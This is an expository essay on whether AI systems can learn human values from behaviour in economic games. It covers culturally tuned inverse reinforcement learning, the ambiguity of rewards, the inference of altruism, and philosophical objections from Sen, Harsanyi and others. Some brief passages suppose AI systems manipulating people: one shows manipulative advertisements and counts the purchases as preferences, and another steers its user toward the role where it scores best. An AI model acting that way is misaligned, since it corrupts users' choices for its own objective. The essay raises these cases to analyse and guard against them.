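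The reward could depend on 18 numbers. Fourteen described where the participant was and which way she faced. The other four recorded whether there was an onion on the bridge, in her pot, in her hands or in the other cook's hands. For both groups, the algorithm assigned a high reward to onions in the pot, which is the point of the game. It assigned more reward to an onion on the bridge, and to the other cook having one, for the Latino group than for the White group. If an onion in the pot counts as 1, the other cook having an onion counts as 0.27 in the Latino reward and 0.08 in the White one.

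The screen also showed both scores, the time left and the bot's calls for help, but none of these was among the 18 numbers. The algorithm therefore could not distinguish a participant who shared because she was ahead, or because the bot had asked, from one who just wanted the other cook to have onions. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards may implicitly capture fairness, since the participant had the easier side of the kitchen. But guilt in the Fehr–Schmidt sense depends on the gap between the two scores, so a reward that leaves out the scores can't represent it.

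To compare the agents, Oliveira and colleagues calculated a sharing ratio by dividing the average reward per step on the way to the bridge by the average reward per step on the way to the pot, after rescaling. If these averages were 0.3 and 0.6, the ratio would be 0.5. The agent trained only on sharing had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino agent, the White agent and the agent trained only on cooking. Even the cooking agent had a ratio above zero, because both trips start with an onion in hand near the onion store. The ratio compares how the reward function scores two routes, so it does not directly measure how often an agent shares.

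Oliveira and colleagues then made six new kitchens by changing the positions of the player and the onions and the layout of the counters. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two and about the same in one. Without further training, the Latino agent had a higher sharing ratio than the White agent in all six.

This is their main argument for learning a reward instead of imitating people directly. An agent that had only copied participants' movements would try to follow the old route even if a counter now blocked it, while one that values onions on the bridge can look for a new route. They also point out that people can inspect a reward. If an agent starts giving everything away, its operator can check how much it values the other cook's onions, which is harder with a large neural network trained to imitate. Both are good reasons to prefer a reward, provided the features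 are right. However, Oliveira and colleagues report no human play in the new kitchens, so the test shows that the Latino reward still favours sharing more than the White reward does when the layout changes, but not that either predicts what people would do there.

### From onions to money

Oliveira and colleagues also used the two rewards outside the kitchen, in a task about donating money. One agent starts with 5 units of money and the other with 2. Each pays 1 or 2 units in expenses at every step. Every six to ten steps, the first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the second receives 2. At each of 100 steps, the first agent can keep its money or donate 1 unit. The Latino agent donated more often than the White agent.

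Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they, not the agents, made the connection between onions and money. They turned "other agent has onion" into "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" into "I have the resource". It would have been at least as natural to base the second on the participant holding an onion, which was also a feature. An onion in the pot was valuable because it would soon become soup and earn points, not because the participant owned it.

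The store of onions also kept refilling in the original game, so a participant who shared one lost only a few seconds. An agent that donates money has less of it afterwards. The experiment therefore measured how much time people would spend on another cook in a game, and applying the result to the donation task requires assuming that they would treat scarce money the same way.

Participants also had no money at stake when they shared, because everyone received $2 for about ten minutes, however many soups they delivered. Oliveira and colleagues say this may have increased the difference between the groups, and that the difference might change if people were paid for each soup.

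Part of the reward in the donation task came from the researchers, who added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. This penalty affects how generous the agents are. Suppose, to simplify, that a donated unit keeps the other agent above zero for one step, and that the donor may later spend one step at zero because of it. Donating then adds 0.27 to the Latino agent's reward or 0.08 to the White agent's. Running out lowers either agent's reward by 2, with 1 from the penalty and 1 from losing the reward for having money. The Latino agent should therefore donate if the risk of running out is below 13.5%, and the White agent if it is below 4%. Without the penalty, these limits would double to 27% and 8%.

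The features also record only whether an agent has any money, so having 1 unit counts as much as having 50. Once an agent has more than it is likely to need, donating barely reduces its own expected reward. Oliveira and colleagues observed that their agents donated more when they were rich and the other agent was broke. The design of the task would produce this pattern with almost any positive weight on the other agent, even though it looks like sensible generosity.

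The researchers suggest a good test: having Latino and White participants play the donation game themselves. They write that the AI would be culturally misaligned if people's choices did not match the predictions. Until someone runs this test, the donation results show only what follows from the two numbers and the researchers' assumptions, and nobody knows whether either group would behave that way.

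### Whose values the reward describes

The two groups' averages in the first round differed by 0.10 onions per soup. The standard deviations were 0.21 for White and 0.28 for Latino participants (about 0.24 pooled), so the groups differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. If sharing followed a bell curve in each group, the two curves would overlap by about 84%. A randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White participant about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

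These figures are approximate because they assume a bell curve, which sharing can't have followed. Nobody can share less than nothing, and both standard deviations are larger than the averages, so many participants must have shared little or nothing while some shared a lot. But the conclusion that the groups overlap heavily does not depend on the exact shape. Group membership accounts for about 4% of the variation in sharing. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, noted that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8%.

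The groups also differed in gender, with women making up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino participants, and men shared more than women. Oliveira and colleagues found that the difference between the groups remained after they controlled for gender, age and politics. However, they describe no such adjustment to the play they used to train the agents, so the "White" reward partly reflects that group's larger share of women. If men shared 0.1 onions per soup more than women, the difference in gender mix would explain about a quarter of the gap between the groups, and if they shared 0.2 more, it would explain about half.

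The later rounds make it harder to treat the rewards as fixed. In the second round, participants moved to the side with the longer walk. The bot left onions on the bridge for half of them and never helped the other half. When they returned to the easier side for the third round, those who had received help shared about twice as many onions per soup as in the first round, and the others shared about as many as before. The difference between the Latino and White groups was no longer statistically significant. If help doubled sharing in both groups, White participants who had received it would have shared about 0.28 onions per soup, more than Latino participants did at the start.

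Oliveira and colleagues trained their agents only on the first round. This makes sense if the aim is to measure how people play before the experiment changes their behaviour. But the third round also shows that many of these people respond to help by helping. An agent with a fixed weight of 0.08 or 0.27 on the other cook's onions cannot represent this tendency.

It is fair to call the Latino reward a summary of how 110 volunteers played for one minute, but calling it the values of Latino people is a much larger claim. The difference in average sharing, about 0.4 standard deviations, could come from a shared standard or from differences in gender, experience with video games or mood.

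If a firm gave every Latino customer an assistant with the reward learned from Latino players, the assistant would be more generous with the customer's money because of how other people had played. Knowing a customer's group would reduce the typical error in predicting his sharing by only about 2%. The firm would do much better to observe each customer or let him decide.

Oliveira and colleagues softened some of their claims. In 2023 they wrote that the learned reward functions govern the agents' "moral values", and in 2025 they changed this to "actions", although the later title still refers to cultural values. They acknowledge that they studied only two groups and one kind of altruism, chose the features specifically for this game, and did not ask participants about their beliefs or intentions. They also cite an experiment in which Maasai men played the trust game differently when the researcher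 described it in terms of a local tradition of gifts, which suggests that a machine would need to learn from many situations. They warn that a machine could learn a community's prejudices, or that someone could use such a machine to imitate a person's culture and gain that person's trust.

### What she wants and what she gets wrong

So far, the method has assumed that people mostly choose the actions with the highest reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what an observer can infer without this assumption. They describe a person as a reward, which is what she wants, and a planner, which is how she turns what she wants into actions, including all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both.

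Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because whatever someone does, there is a possible planner that ignores the reward and produces exactly that behaviour.

The table gives five very different explanations of why a responder might reject $2 out of $10, and all of them fit her choice perfectly.

| What she wants | Value of accepting | Value of rejecting | How she decides |
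|---|---|---|---|
| Money and equality (α = 0.5) | −1 | 0 | picks the better option |
| Only money | 2 | 0 | loses her temper at low offers |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | rejects low offers by reflex |
| To do exactly what she does | 0 | 1 | picks the better option |
| The reverse of money and equality | 1 | 0 | picks the worse option |

A machine that pursued its reward competently would reject the $2 if it were rewarded for money and equality, but accept it if it were rewarded for money alone. If it were rewarded for doing exactly what she does, it would copy everything she did, including her mistakes. If it had the reversed reward, it would look for deals that left her poor and far behind the other player.

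The reversed reward fits any set of choices exactly as well as the original, because changing the sign of every utility and of the noise parameter λ leaves every probability in the logit rule the same. Researchers rule it out by requiring λ to be positive, which assumes that people tend to choose what they want. That assumption is surely true, but it cannot be inferred from the choices alone.

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both a reward and a planner. Reversing both parts takes only a couple of minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. The pairs in which she wants nothing, or wants to do exactly what she does, are among the simplest possible, because one part is trivial and the other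 just restates her behaviour.

A realistic description of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify where she goes wrong and by how much. For example, people will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include such facts. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic description is longer, and their proofs about the simpler pairs assume a reasonable programming language. If the conjecture is right, choosing the simplest explanation would usually mean choosing one that nobody believes.

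### Assumptions about human error

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people work out what others want every day, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that people cannot have learned these from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. They write that the result is "no reason for despair", because a few such assumptions might be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data.

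Researchers have already tried several models of how people plan imperfectly. Some of the work Armstrong and Mindermann review allows for people who are short-sighted or give the future too little weight. One group estimated how far ahead players planned in simple economic games and how impulsive they were. Another approach starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit people's systematic mistakes.

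Assumptions of this kind easily rule out the possibility that a responder wants the reverse of what she pursues. They help much less in deciding whether she cares about equality or lost her temper, because people themselves disagree about that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. In another study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A machine meant to learn a culture's values would therefore first need an assumption about what counts as a mistake, and people in that culture might not share the designer's assumption.

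An assumption about mistakes can even make two groups with the same values appear to differ. In the earlier example, a player who valued the other cook's onion at 0.17 passed 16% of her onions when λ was 0.5. If players in another group had the same reward but were less used to the controls, so that their λ was 0.7, they would pass about 23%. A researcher who assumed a λ of 0.5 for both groups would infer that the second group valued the other cook's onion at 0.41, more than twice as much as the first. There is no sign that this explains the difference Oliveira and colleagues found, but someone would have to estimate each group's noise separately to rule it out.

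### Richer data

A designer can also collect more than choices. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have calculated that her hand is probably better. Or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and have decided from his confidence that his hand is better. To decide between these explanations, most people would be satisfied with seeing what she did when she knew Bob's cards. Experimenters do something similar when they vary who will see a gift or whether the other player can refuse it.

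A designer could also ask people why they played as they did. If the responder says that she rejected the $2 because she lost her temper, it becomes more likely that she only wanted money. Her answer is itself behaviour, and it would also fit someone who always says the opposite of what she thinks. The mild assumption that people usually try to tell the truth about themselves excludes that possibility, and it is easier to defend than a detailed theory of their mistakes. This assumption is less reliable when people have a reason to mislead or don't know their own motives.

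More data helps only if the machine has not influenced it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system could show people manipulative advertisements, observe that they buy the products, and treat the purchases as evidence that they like them. The onion experiment contains a harmless version of this problem. A bot that first helped people and then learned from them would infer a higher value for sharing than one that learned from them straight away. (People may also change how they play once they know that a machine is learning from them.)

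### Watching people in different company

Another remedy is to watch the same person in several environments. This works for a milder ambiguity, in which a rational person's choices in one environment fit several rewards. Her choices in other environments eliminate some of them. More observation can't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by itself, because they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. But once a researcher has assumed something about how people plan, watching them in different environments can be very useful.

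Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, show this for altruism. In their model, each player's reward is

own reward + w × average of the other players' own rewards

where w is the player's altruism. A w of 0 means that she ignores the others, and a negative w means that she wants them to do badly. The difficulty is that the same action can come from either part of the formula.

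Suppose a cook will give up at most 3 points to pass an onion to a colleague who gains 4 from it. She may simply enjoy passing onions, she may put a weight w of 0.75 on her colleague's points, or it may be some of each. This choice alone can't separate the two motives, but pairing her with a second colleague, who gains only 1, can. Suppose she will give up at most 1.5 points for this colleague. If r is what she gets from the act of passing, then r + 4w = 3 and r + w = 1.5, so w is 0.5 and r is 1.

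The researcher also has to find out what the colleagues gain, so each of them needs to appear in more than one group. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if every player appears in two groups that differ enough, an observer can recover each player's altruism exactly and their own reward up to a constant. They assume that players know what the others want and play an equilibrium with logit-style noise.

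In Villin and Dimitrakakis's tests on randomly generated three-player games, their best method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 when given data from four different groups, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. With the same amount of data from a single group, the error was 0.352. The method treats a reward as more plausible when play is closer to equilibrium under that reward, but it does not require players to be in equilibrium. The players were all simulated, and Villin and Dimitrakakis say it is unclear whether their measures of imperfect play capture human irrationality.

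They also built a simulated kitchen with three slightly antisocial cooks, two of whom worked at a time. They inferred what each cook wanted, then replaced one of them with an AI partner whose altruism they could set to any level. When they had observed all three pairs, the partner helped the remaining cook about as much as a partner given his true reward. With a rival method that used observations of only one pair, raising the AI's altruism did not make the cook better off, and sometimes made him worse off. This could happen if, for example, a cook blocked the pot out of spite and the algorithm inferred that he liked standing there, because an altruistic partner would then help him stand there.

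The participants in the onion experiment all played with the same kind of bot in the first round, so the 0.27 in the Latino reward could reflect concern for the other cook, enjoyment of using the bridge or a habit of answering calls for help. Pairing them with partners who benefited by different amounts would help to separate these. But Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that a player is equally altruistic towards everyone, although the participants who received help went on to share twice as much. If w can differ from one partner to the next, the two equations in the example contain three unknowns, so adding a second partner is no longer enough to solve them. Villin and Dimitrakakis leave altruism that depends on past events for future work.

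## From what people do to what a machine should value

Suppose Villin and Dimitrakakis's method worked as well on people as on simulated cooks, so that a researcher could recover exactly how much weight each person puts on other people's money. A designer would still need an argument for building those weights into a machine.

1. People choose X, although it costs them money.
2. So they prefer X.
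3. So they value X.
4. So a machine should pursue X.

Doubts about hidden motives, laboratory settings and random mistakes all concern the first two lines. Even if both lines are true when X is refusing $2 out of $10, we still need to ask whether people who prefer to refuse also think that refusing is right and, if they do, whether a machine should refuse too.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough to align an AI system with human values. People click on links that do them no good, for example. If people don't always prefer what they value, a designer can ask them more questions about their values, but that won't help if what they value is wrong for a machine.

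### Preferring and valuing

The argument relies on two meanings of the word "prefer". In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that a preference is only an ordering of two options, which could represent a disposition to choose one, a liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. A responder who refuses $2 is disposed to refuse it, but she may still judge that she should have taken the money.

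The philosopher Daniel Hausman avoids this ambiguity by defining a preference as the judgement. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), a preference is a ranking that reflects everything the person considers relevant. Choices then depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo kills himself because he believes that Juliet is dead, so nobody should infer that he would rather die than live with her. On this definition, it is easy to infer what people value from what they prefer, but hard to infer what they prefer from what they choose. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory starts from choices and treats a preference as a formal description of them, which makes the step from preferences to values the hard one. On either definition, the designer has to explain how she gets from what people do to what they think best.

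In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), the economist Amartya Sen used the prisoner's dilemma to argue that people sometimes act as if they had preferences other than their own. Two players who care only about their own earnings will both defect and, with the usual payoffs, earn $1 each. If they both act as if they wanted to cooperate with anyone who cooperates, they earn $3 each and better satisfy their real preferences. A researcher who saw them pass up the $5 for defecting alone, and fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula, would give each a β (guilt) of at least 0.4, although neither minds earning more than the other.

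*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely a means to something else. By that definition, these two players don't value cooperation. They follow a rule because they benefit when both follow it, and they might want a machine to drop the rule as soon as it stopped benefiting them.

Other people follow a rule without any further aim. In *Conclusion*, a summary of Sen's views, Peacock notes that Sen does not think every choice needs a goal. This is awkward for a designer, because a reward function is a way of stating a goal. Suppose a second mover in the trust game promised to share and then kept all $40. A reward that depends only on the final amounts gives this the same score as keeping the money without a promise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that reward functions can't easily express a wish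 to keep promises unless the designer includes the relevant history in her description of each situation.

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment with an example that *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes. Someone who feels ill on learning that other people are being tortured shows sympathy, while someone who feels no worse but thinks the torture is wrong, and is ready to do something to stop it, shows commitment.

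Two players in a dictator game might each give away $4 out of $10, one from sympathy and the other from commitment. The first feels better for giving, so a machine that looked after her welfare would give too. The second feels no better and is $4 poorer, so a machine that looked after her welfare would keep the money, while one that acted on her principles would give it. Both players make the same choice, so a designer can't work out which machine to build from any formula fitted to their choices.

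Sen also tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large one. The second asks which apple the first would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, because that is the one he got. If the first boy had wanted his friend to have the large apple, he would have been content. He was following a rule of good manners, and he expected his friend to follow it too. Someone who had only watched him take small apples would have concluded that he preferred them.

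Hausman would count the boy's manners as part of his preferences, because the boy considers them relevant. Sen objected to describing a person by a single "all-purpose preference ordering". Economists may reasonably prefer Hausman's usage, but a designer has to know both what makes someone's life go better and what that person thinks is right, and a single ranking combines the two.

Sen proposed that people also rank their own preference rankings. *Amartya Sen's commitments* gives the example of someone who wishes she liked vegetarian food more. A responder who regrets refusing $2 may have an α (envy) of 0.5 and wish it were zero. Sen wrote that observing choices can't establish how much commitment matters, and that researchers also need introspection and discussion. A designer who asks the responder about her refusal may learn that she doesn't endorse it. But the preferences people wish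 they had aren't always better than the ones they have, since another responder might accept the $2 and wish she were more vindictive.

People's choices can fall short of the standards they endorse. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) cites research on "bounded ethicality", in which people act against their own moral beliefs, often without noticing. One form is motivated blindness, in which people fail to notice unethical behaviour when noticing it would be against their interests. The dictators who left the other player's payoff hidden and took the $6 may be an example. If so, their choices understate how fair they think people should be.

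A person's circumstances can also lower what she asks for. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes Sen's remark that people who have had few opportunities may be more easily reconciled to deprivation. Suppose a woman used to bad deals has an α of 0.1, and a man used to good ones has an α of 1. By the Fehr–Schmidt formula, her bargaining assistant would accept any offer above about 83 cents out of $10, while his would accept only offers above about $3.33. Each assistant would copy its user correctly, and the woman would keep getting bad deals.

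Part of the problem is that a single number doesn't show why someone made a choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each of her standards, weighs the standards against one another if she can, and then acts. One responder might refuse $2 because she believes in equal shares, and another because he won't let anyone insult him. Both fit the same α. If a lottery made the offer, the first would still object, but the second would have no reason to feel insulted. A designer could predict this difference if she knew their standards, but not from α alone, which gives the same prediction for both.

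Some people can't weigh their standards against each other. A responder may be unable to say whether $3 is worth the loss of self-respect. If she valued the two equally, she would accept $3.10, but she may be just as unsure about that offer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have such incomplete preferences. She still has to accept or reject the offer. The logit rule, which allows for random mistakes, treats her wavering as noise around an exact exchange rate between money and self-respect, although she has no such rate.

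### The missing "ought"

Even if people do value refusing greedy offers, and would say so after calm reflection, that is still a fact about people. In the eighteenth century, David Hume complained that moral writers move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. Kim and colleagues make the same complaint about AI systems that learn values only by observation. Their modest version of Hume's point is that premises containing nothing normative can't validly support a normative conclusion.

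An earlier version, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019), gives the example of someone who argues that few people are honest, so dishonesty is ethical. The argument "most dictators give something, so a machine ought to give something" has the same form, and sounds better only because most readers already approve of giving.

Adding the premise that machines ought to have our values makes the argument valid. Kim and colleagues accept this but ask what justifies the premise. They call a similar premise "unacceptable on its face", because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery.

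They propose starting from ethical principles and using observation to find out what the principles require in a particular case. One of these, generalisation, roughly forbids acting on reasons that would defeat themselves if everyone with the same reasons acted alike. Consider a second mover who keeps all $40 simply because it pays. If every second mover did so for that reason, and first movers knew it, first movers might never hand over the decision, and there would be no $40 to keep. Trust game experiments can show whether first movers really would stop trusting, and under the principle, the answer helps determine whether keeping the money for that reason is wrong.

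This is a better use of the data, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they leave the principle itself largely undefended. They also argue that professional philosophers' moral intuitions are as open to bias as anyone else's. So a designer who prefers principles to behaviour still has to justify her principles to people who may hold different ones. Gabriel points out that any AI system has to follow somebody's beliefs about value, since nobody can build value itself into it. A designer can therefore start from what people believe despite Hume's gap, but someone has to argue for following these people's beliefs, on this subject, in a machine.

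### Harsanyi's filter

The economist John Harsanyi offered one such argument. He thought morality consists in satisfying everyone's preferences, giving each person equal weight. But *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) excludes antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that we count other people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another.

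Suppose a machine adds up the satisfaction of three people without the exclusion, and two of them dislike the third so much that each dollar he receives bothers each of them as much as losing 50 cents. Giving him a dollar adds 1 for him and subtracts 0.5 for each of the others, so the total does not change and the machine has no reason to give him anything. If the other two were equally fond of him instead, giving him a dollar would add 2, so the machine's decision to give him money would depend on how well liked he is.

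Designers often cite a theorem of Harsanyi's in favour of adding up people's preferences. Under certain assumptions about rationality and shared beliefs, a machine that always follows people's unanimous preferences must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that the theorem applies most naturally to preferences about a person's own welfare, which leave out concern for others. If they are right, a designer who follows Harsanyi doesn't need α or β, because the sum already includes everyone's welfare, and putting people's social preferences into it would count some people twice.

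A designer who wants to use social preferences has to decide which ones to filter out. If α measures envy, Harsanyi's rule sets it to zero, and the machine accepts any offer, however small. But many responders would say they were objecting to unfairness, which Harsanyi did not exclude. Either motive could produce the same α, so the designer cannot tell from the estimate alone whether the rule applies.

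She could filter the dispositions by earnings alone, keeping any that make the group richer. Every fine in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment cost the punisher one token and the target three, so each one made the group four tokens poorer at the time. A filter based on immediate earnings would therefore remove all punishment, while one based on whether punishment raised contributions would keep Boston's punishment and remove Muscat's antisocial punishment. Someone has to choose between these standards and a third that also considers how the money is shared. She can't use the players' choices to decide, because those choices are what she is filtering.

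Kim and colleagues describe the same problem in other systems. Researchers built a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. On a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle people, so its behaviour depended on which pedestrians its designers had chosen. Another example is the Moral Machine, a website that collected millions of judgements about whom a self-driving car should save. Its scenarios did not mention race. Kim and colleagues argue that leaving race out was an ethical choice, and that it also made the results a less accurate description of what people prefer.

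Filtering may still be right. Nearly everyone would want to remove the malice, and Gabriel agrees that unfiltered preferences are a poor guide. But he notes that correcting people's preferences, even just for ignorance and bad reasoning, isn't strictly empirical. A designer who filters can't say she took her values from the data. At most, she can use the data to choose among options that her own standard already permits, such as offering 40% or 50% of a sum.

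### A standard for people and a standard for an assistant

Even a value that passes every filter may be appropriate for people but not for machines that work for them. Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI system could be designed to follow. The table applies them to an invented case in which a bargaining assistant receives a final offer of $2 out of $10 for its user.

| What the assistant follows | The facts in this case | What it does |
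|---|---|---|
| Her instructions | She told it to refuse anything under $3 | refuses |
| Her intentions | She meant this as a bargaining position, not for final offers | accepts |
| Her revealed preferences | She has always refused $2 herself | refuses |
| Her informed preferences | She refuses to teach people a lesson, and would stop if she knew that nobody learns it | accepts |
| Her interests | She needs the money | accepts |
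| Values | Her community holds that nobody should reward greed | refuses |

The games measure only players' revealed preferences. Gabriel favours principles that combine several aims, such as following a person's wishes unless this would harm someone else.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that the right standard depends on the machine's job, and that a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what its user wants. It helps her with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best, lets her values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm other people on her behalf. They argue that much training of language models already works this way, whatever its developers call it. The people who rate a model's answers usually judge how helpful or harmless each one is, and so how well the model does its job.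 Participants in a dictator game are asked only to divide some money, not to judge how a good dictator would divide it.

On this view, an assistant probably should not feel or imitate envy, because it does not have to live with the humiliation of accepting a bad split, as its user would. It may still have a good reason to refuse low offers, because people who expect a refusal will offer more. Suppose that proposers offer $4 if they know that the assistant refuses anything less, and $2 otherwise. Refusing $2 then earns more on average than accepting every offer if more than half of the proposers know, since accepting everything would earn $2 each time. An assistant that reasons this way would accept the $2 when nobody could learn from a refusal, while one with an α of 0.5 would refuse it anyway. A user who cares more about her dignity than about the money can tell the assistant so.

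Punishment is harder to justify. Someone who fines a free-rider in the laboratory spends her own money and belongs to the group he let down. An assistant would be spending its user's money, and if it misjudged people, it could repeat the mistake in thousands of groups. A marketplace may reasonably use software to suspend sellers who cheat, because enforcing its rules is part of running it. But sellers should be able to read those rules and appeal, and neither α nor β gives them a way to do either.

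Whether reciprocity is right depends on who is owed the favour. In the trust game, sending money back to someone who trusted you is one of the more attractive things people do. But a purchasing manager who repays a supplier's gift with a contract is taking a bribe. An AI assistant that buys things for a company should therefore ignore favours from suppliers. It should still keep the promises it makes on the company's behalf, because those promises bind the company.

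*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people apply different norms to humans and to language models. This supports the argument from roles but can't prove it, because a survey shows only what people consider appropriate, not what a machine should value. Roles can also be unjust. For a long time, people thought a good servant never answered back, and a designer who copied that standard would copy the injustice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that role standards are often contested, and want the people affected to negotiate them.

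Fitting a separate objective to each role also creates a technical problem. Suppose an assistant earns an average score of 60 when it bargains for its user and 36 when it mediates between her and a neighbour. If it maximises its total score, it has a reason to persuade her that every dispute calls for bargaining. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest making outcomes in different roles incomparable, so that the assistant does its best in whichever role it has and doesn't try to switch roles. They say it is unclear how to build this on a large scale.

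### What the choices can still support

Defenders of behavioural evidence have good replies, which support different parts of the argument. The most familiar is that people can endorse a standard without giving anything up for it. Almost anyone will say that people should share, so a designer who relied on such statements might build a machine with standards that nobody would give up money to uphold. A responder who gives up $2 has shown that she will accept at least that loss. Her choice is also some evidence of how much the standard is worth to her, which a slogan about fairness is not.

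This helps with the step from preferring to valuing, but only when someone both gives something up for a standard and endorses that standard. People who lose their temper or are addicted to something make sacrifices for things they don't endorse. The designer therefore has good evidence of a value if the person approves of the sacrifice, but evidence only of how strong the impulse was if the person regrets it.

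Behaviour can also be evidence for values without being the same thing as values. Suppose that 60% of people believe that one should refuse lopsided offers. Of those who believe this, 70% refuse $2, and of those who don't, 30% refuse it because they get angry. Someone who refuses is then about 78% likely to hold the belief, compared with 60% before she chose. The step from preferring to valuing is therefore justified as a matter of probability, but a researcher can find the 70% and the 30% only by asking people what they believe as well as watching what they do.

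Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would improve this evidence by giving more weight to choices people make after longer thought. They recommend assuming that people use limited time and mental effort sensibly, which could help an algorithm tell mistakes from preferences. This assumption suits a player who misjudges a complicated gamble, but it may not suit one who loses her temper over a simple split. Longer thought also won't help people who have used it to reach a convenient excuse.

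In *Natural Justice* (2005), Ken Binmore argues that fairness norms evolved because they help people to coordinate. In a simple bargaining game, two people each demand a share of $10 without talking, and they get what they demand only if the total is no more than $10. Any two demands that add up to exactly $10 are stable, because a player who asks for more gets nothing and one who asks for less gets less. People need a shared expectation, such as "half each", to settle on one of these splits. A machine that asks for $6 among people who ask for $5 will get nothing, even if its designer had good reasons for the larger demand.

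Gabriel similarly says that it may be prudent to align AI with a community's moral beliefs, because those beliefs help people solve collective problems. This is a reason for a machine to follow the local norm if its designer wants it to get along with people. It applies even if people don't value the norm, as long as they expect one another to follow it.

However, a bad norm can be just as stable as a good one. If everyone expects men to demand $7 and women to demand $3, a woman who demands $5 from a man gets nothing. Binmore does not claim any higher authority for norms that have evolved. Kim and colleagues likewise object to having machines learn ethics through simulated evolution, because a norm can evolve without being valid. A designer can therefore use behavioural data to learn how much a machine will lose by departing from the 7–3 split, but she has to decide whether it should accept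 that loss.

More recent work offers two further defences. Oliveira and colleagues (2025) compare a machine that learns from its community to a child. But parents also praise some of what a child copies and forbid the rest, applying standards of their own. Chen and colleagues (2026) defend the economists' formulas on the grounds that the public can understand them. That is a good reason to write a machine's objective as a formula. But on this defence, the numbers in the formula can no longer be justified by how people behave, and people must decide what they should be through public argument.

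The safest defence of using the experimental data is that a designer needs to know how people will respond to her machine, whatever she wants it to do. This defence makes no claim about values. Gabriel mentions a study in which researchers estimated how selfish or cooperative other drivers were, so that a self-driving car could predict their behaviour. The car leaves a selfish driver more room without becoming selfish itself. This use of the data needs only the first two lines of the argument and could benefit a machine with almost any objective.

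## Asking players to judge the rules instead of copying their play

If people's play is most useful for predicting what they will do, a designer needs another source for a machine's objective. She could let people play a game under different rules and ask which rules they prefer. Someone who keeps her money in a public-goods game may still want a rule that stops everyone, including her, from doing so. If the machine learned from her opinion of the rules instead of copying her play, it would learn to discourage keeping the money rather than to keep it.

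Researchers at the AI company DeepMind have tried two versions of this idea. In one, players vote on how to divide the proceeds of a game. In the other, they choose a principle for an AI system before they know how it will affect them.

### A rule designed to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used a four-player public-goods game. In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins each. Each player decides how much to contribute to a common fund, which grows by 60%. A referee then divides the fund according to a rule, and the players later vote on the rule.

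The three main alternatives to the machine's rule have names from political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule returns 1.6 coins to each player for every coin they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, so 2 coins out of 4 count as much as 5 out of 10. If the rich player contributes 5 of his 10 coins and the other three players each contribute all 4 of theirs, the fund is worth 27.2 coins.

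| Rule | Rich player gets back | Each other player gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

All three rules have drawbacks. The strict egalitarian rule is the one used in the ordinary public-goods game, and contributions fell over the ten rounds, as they usually do in that game. The libertarian rule makes contributing profitable for everyone, and contributions rose, but it does nothing about the unequal start. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in the example puts in 5 coins and gets back 3.9, so he would do better to contribute nothing. In the experiment, the poorer players learned to contribute more under this rule, but the rich player did not.

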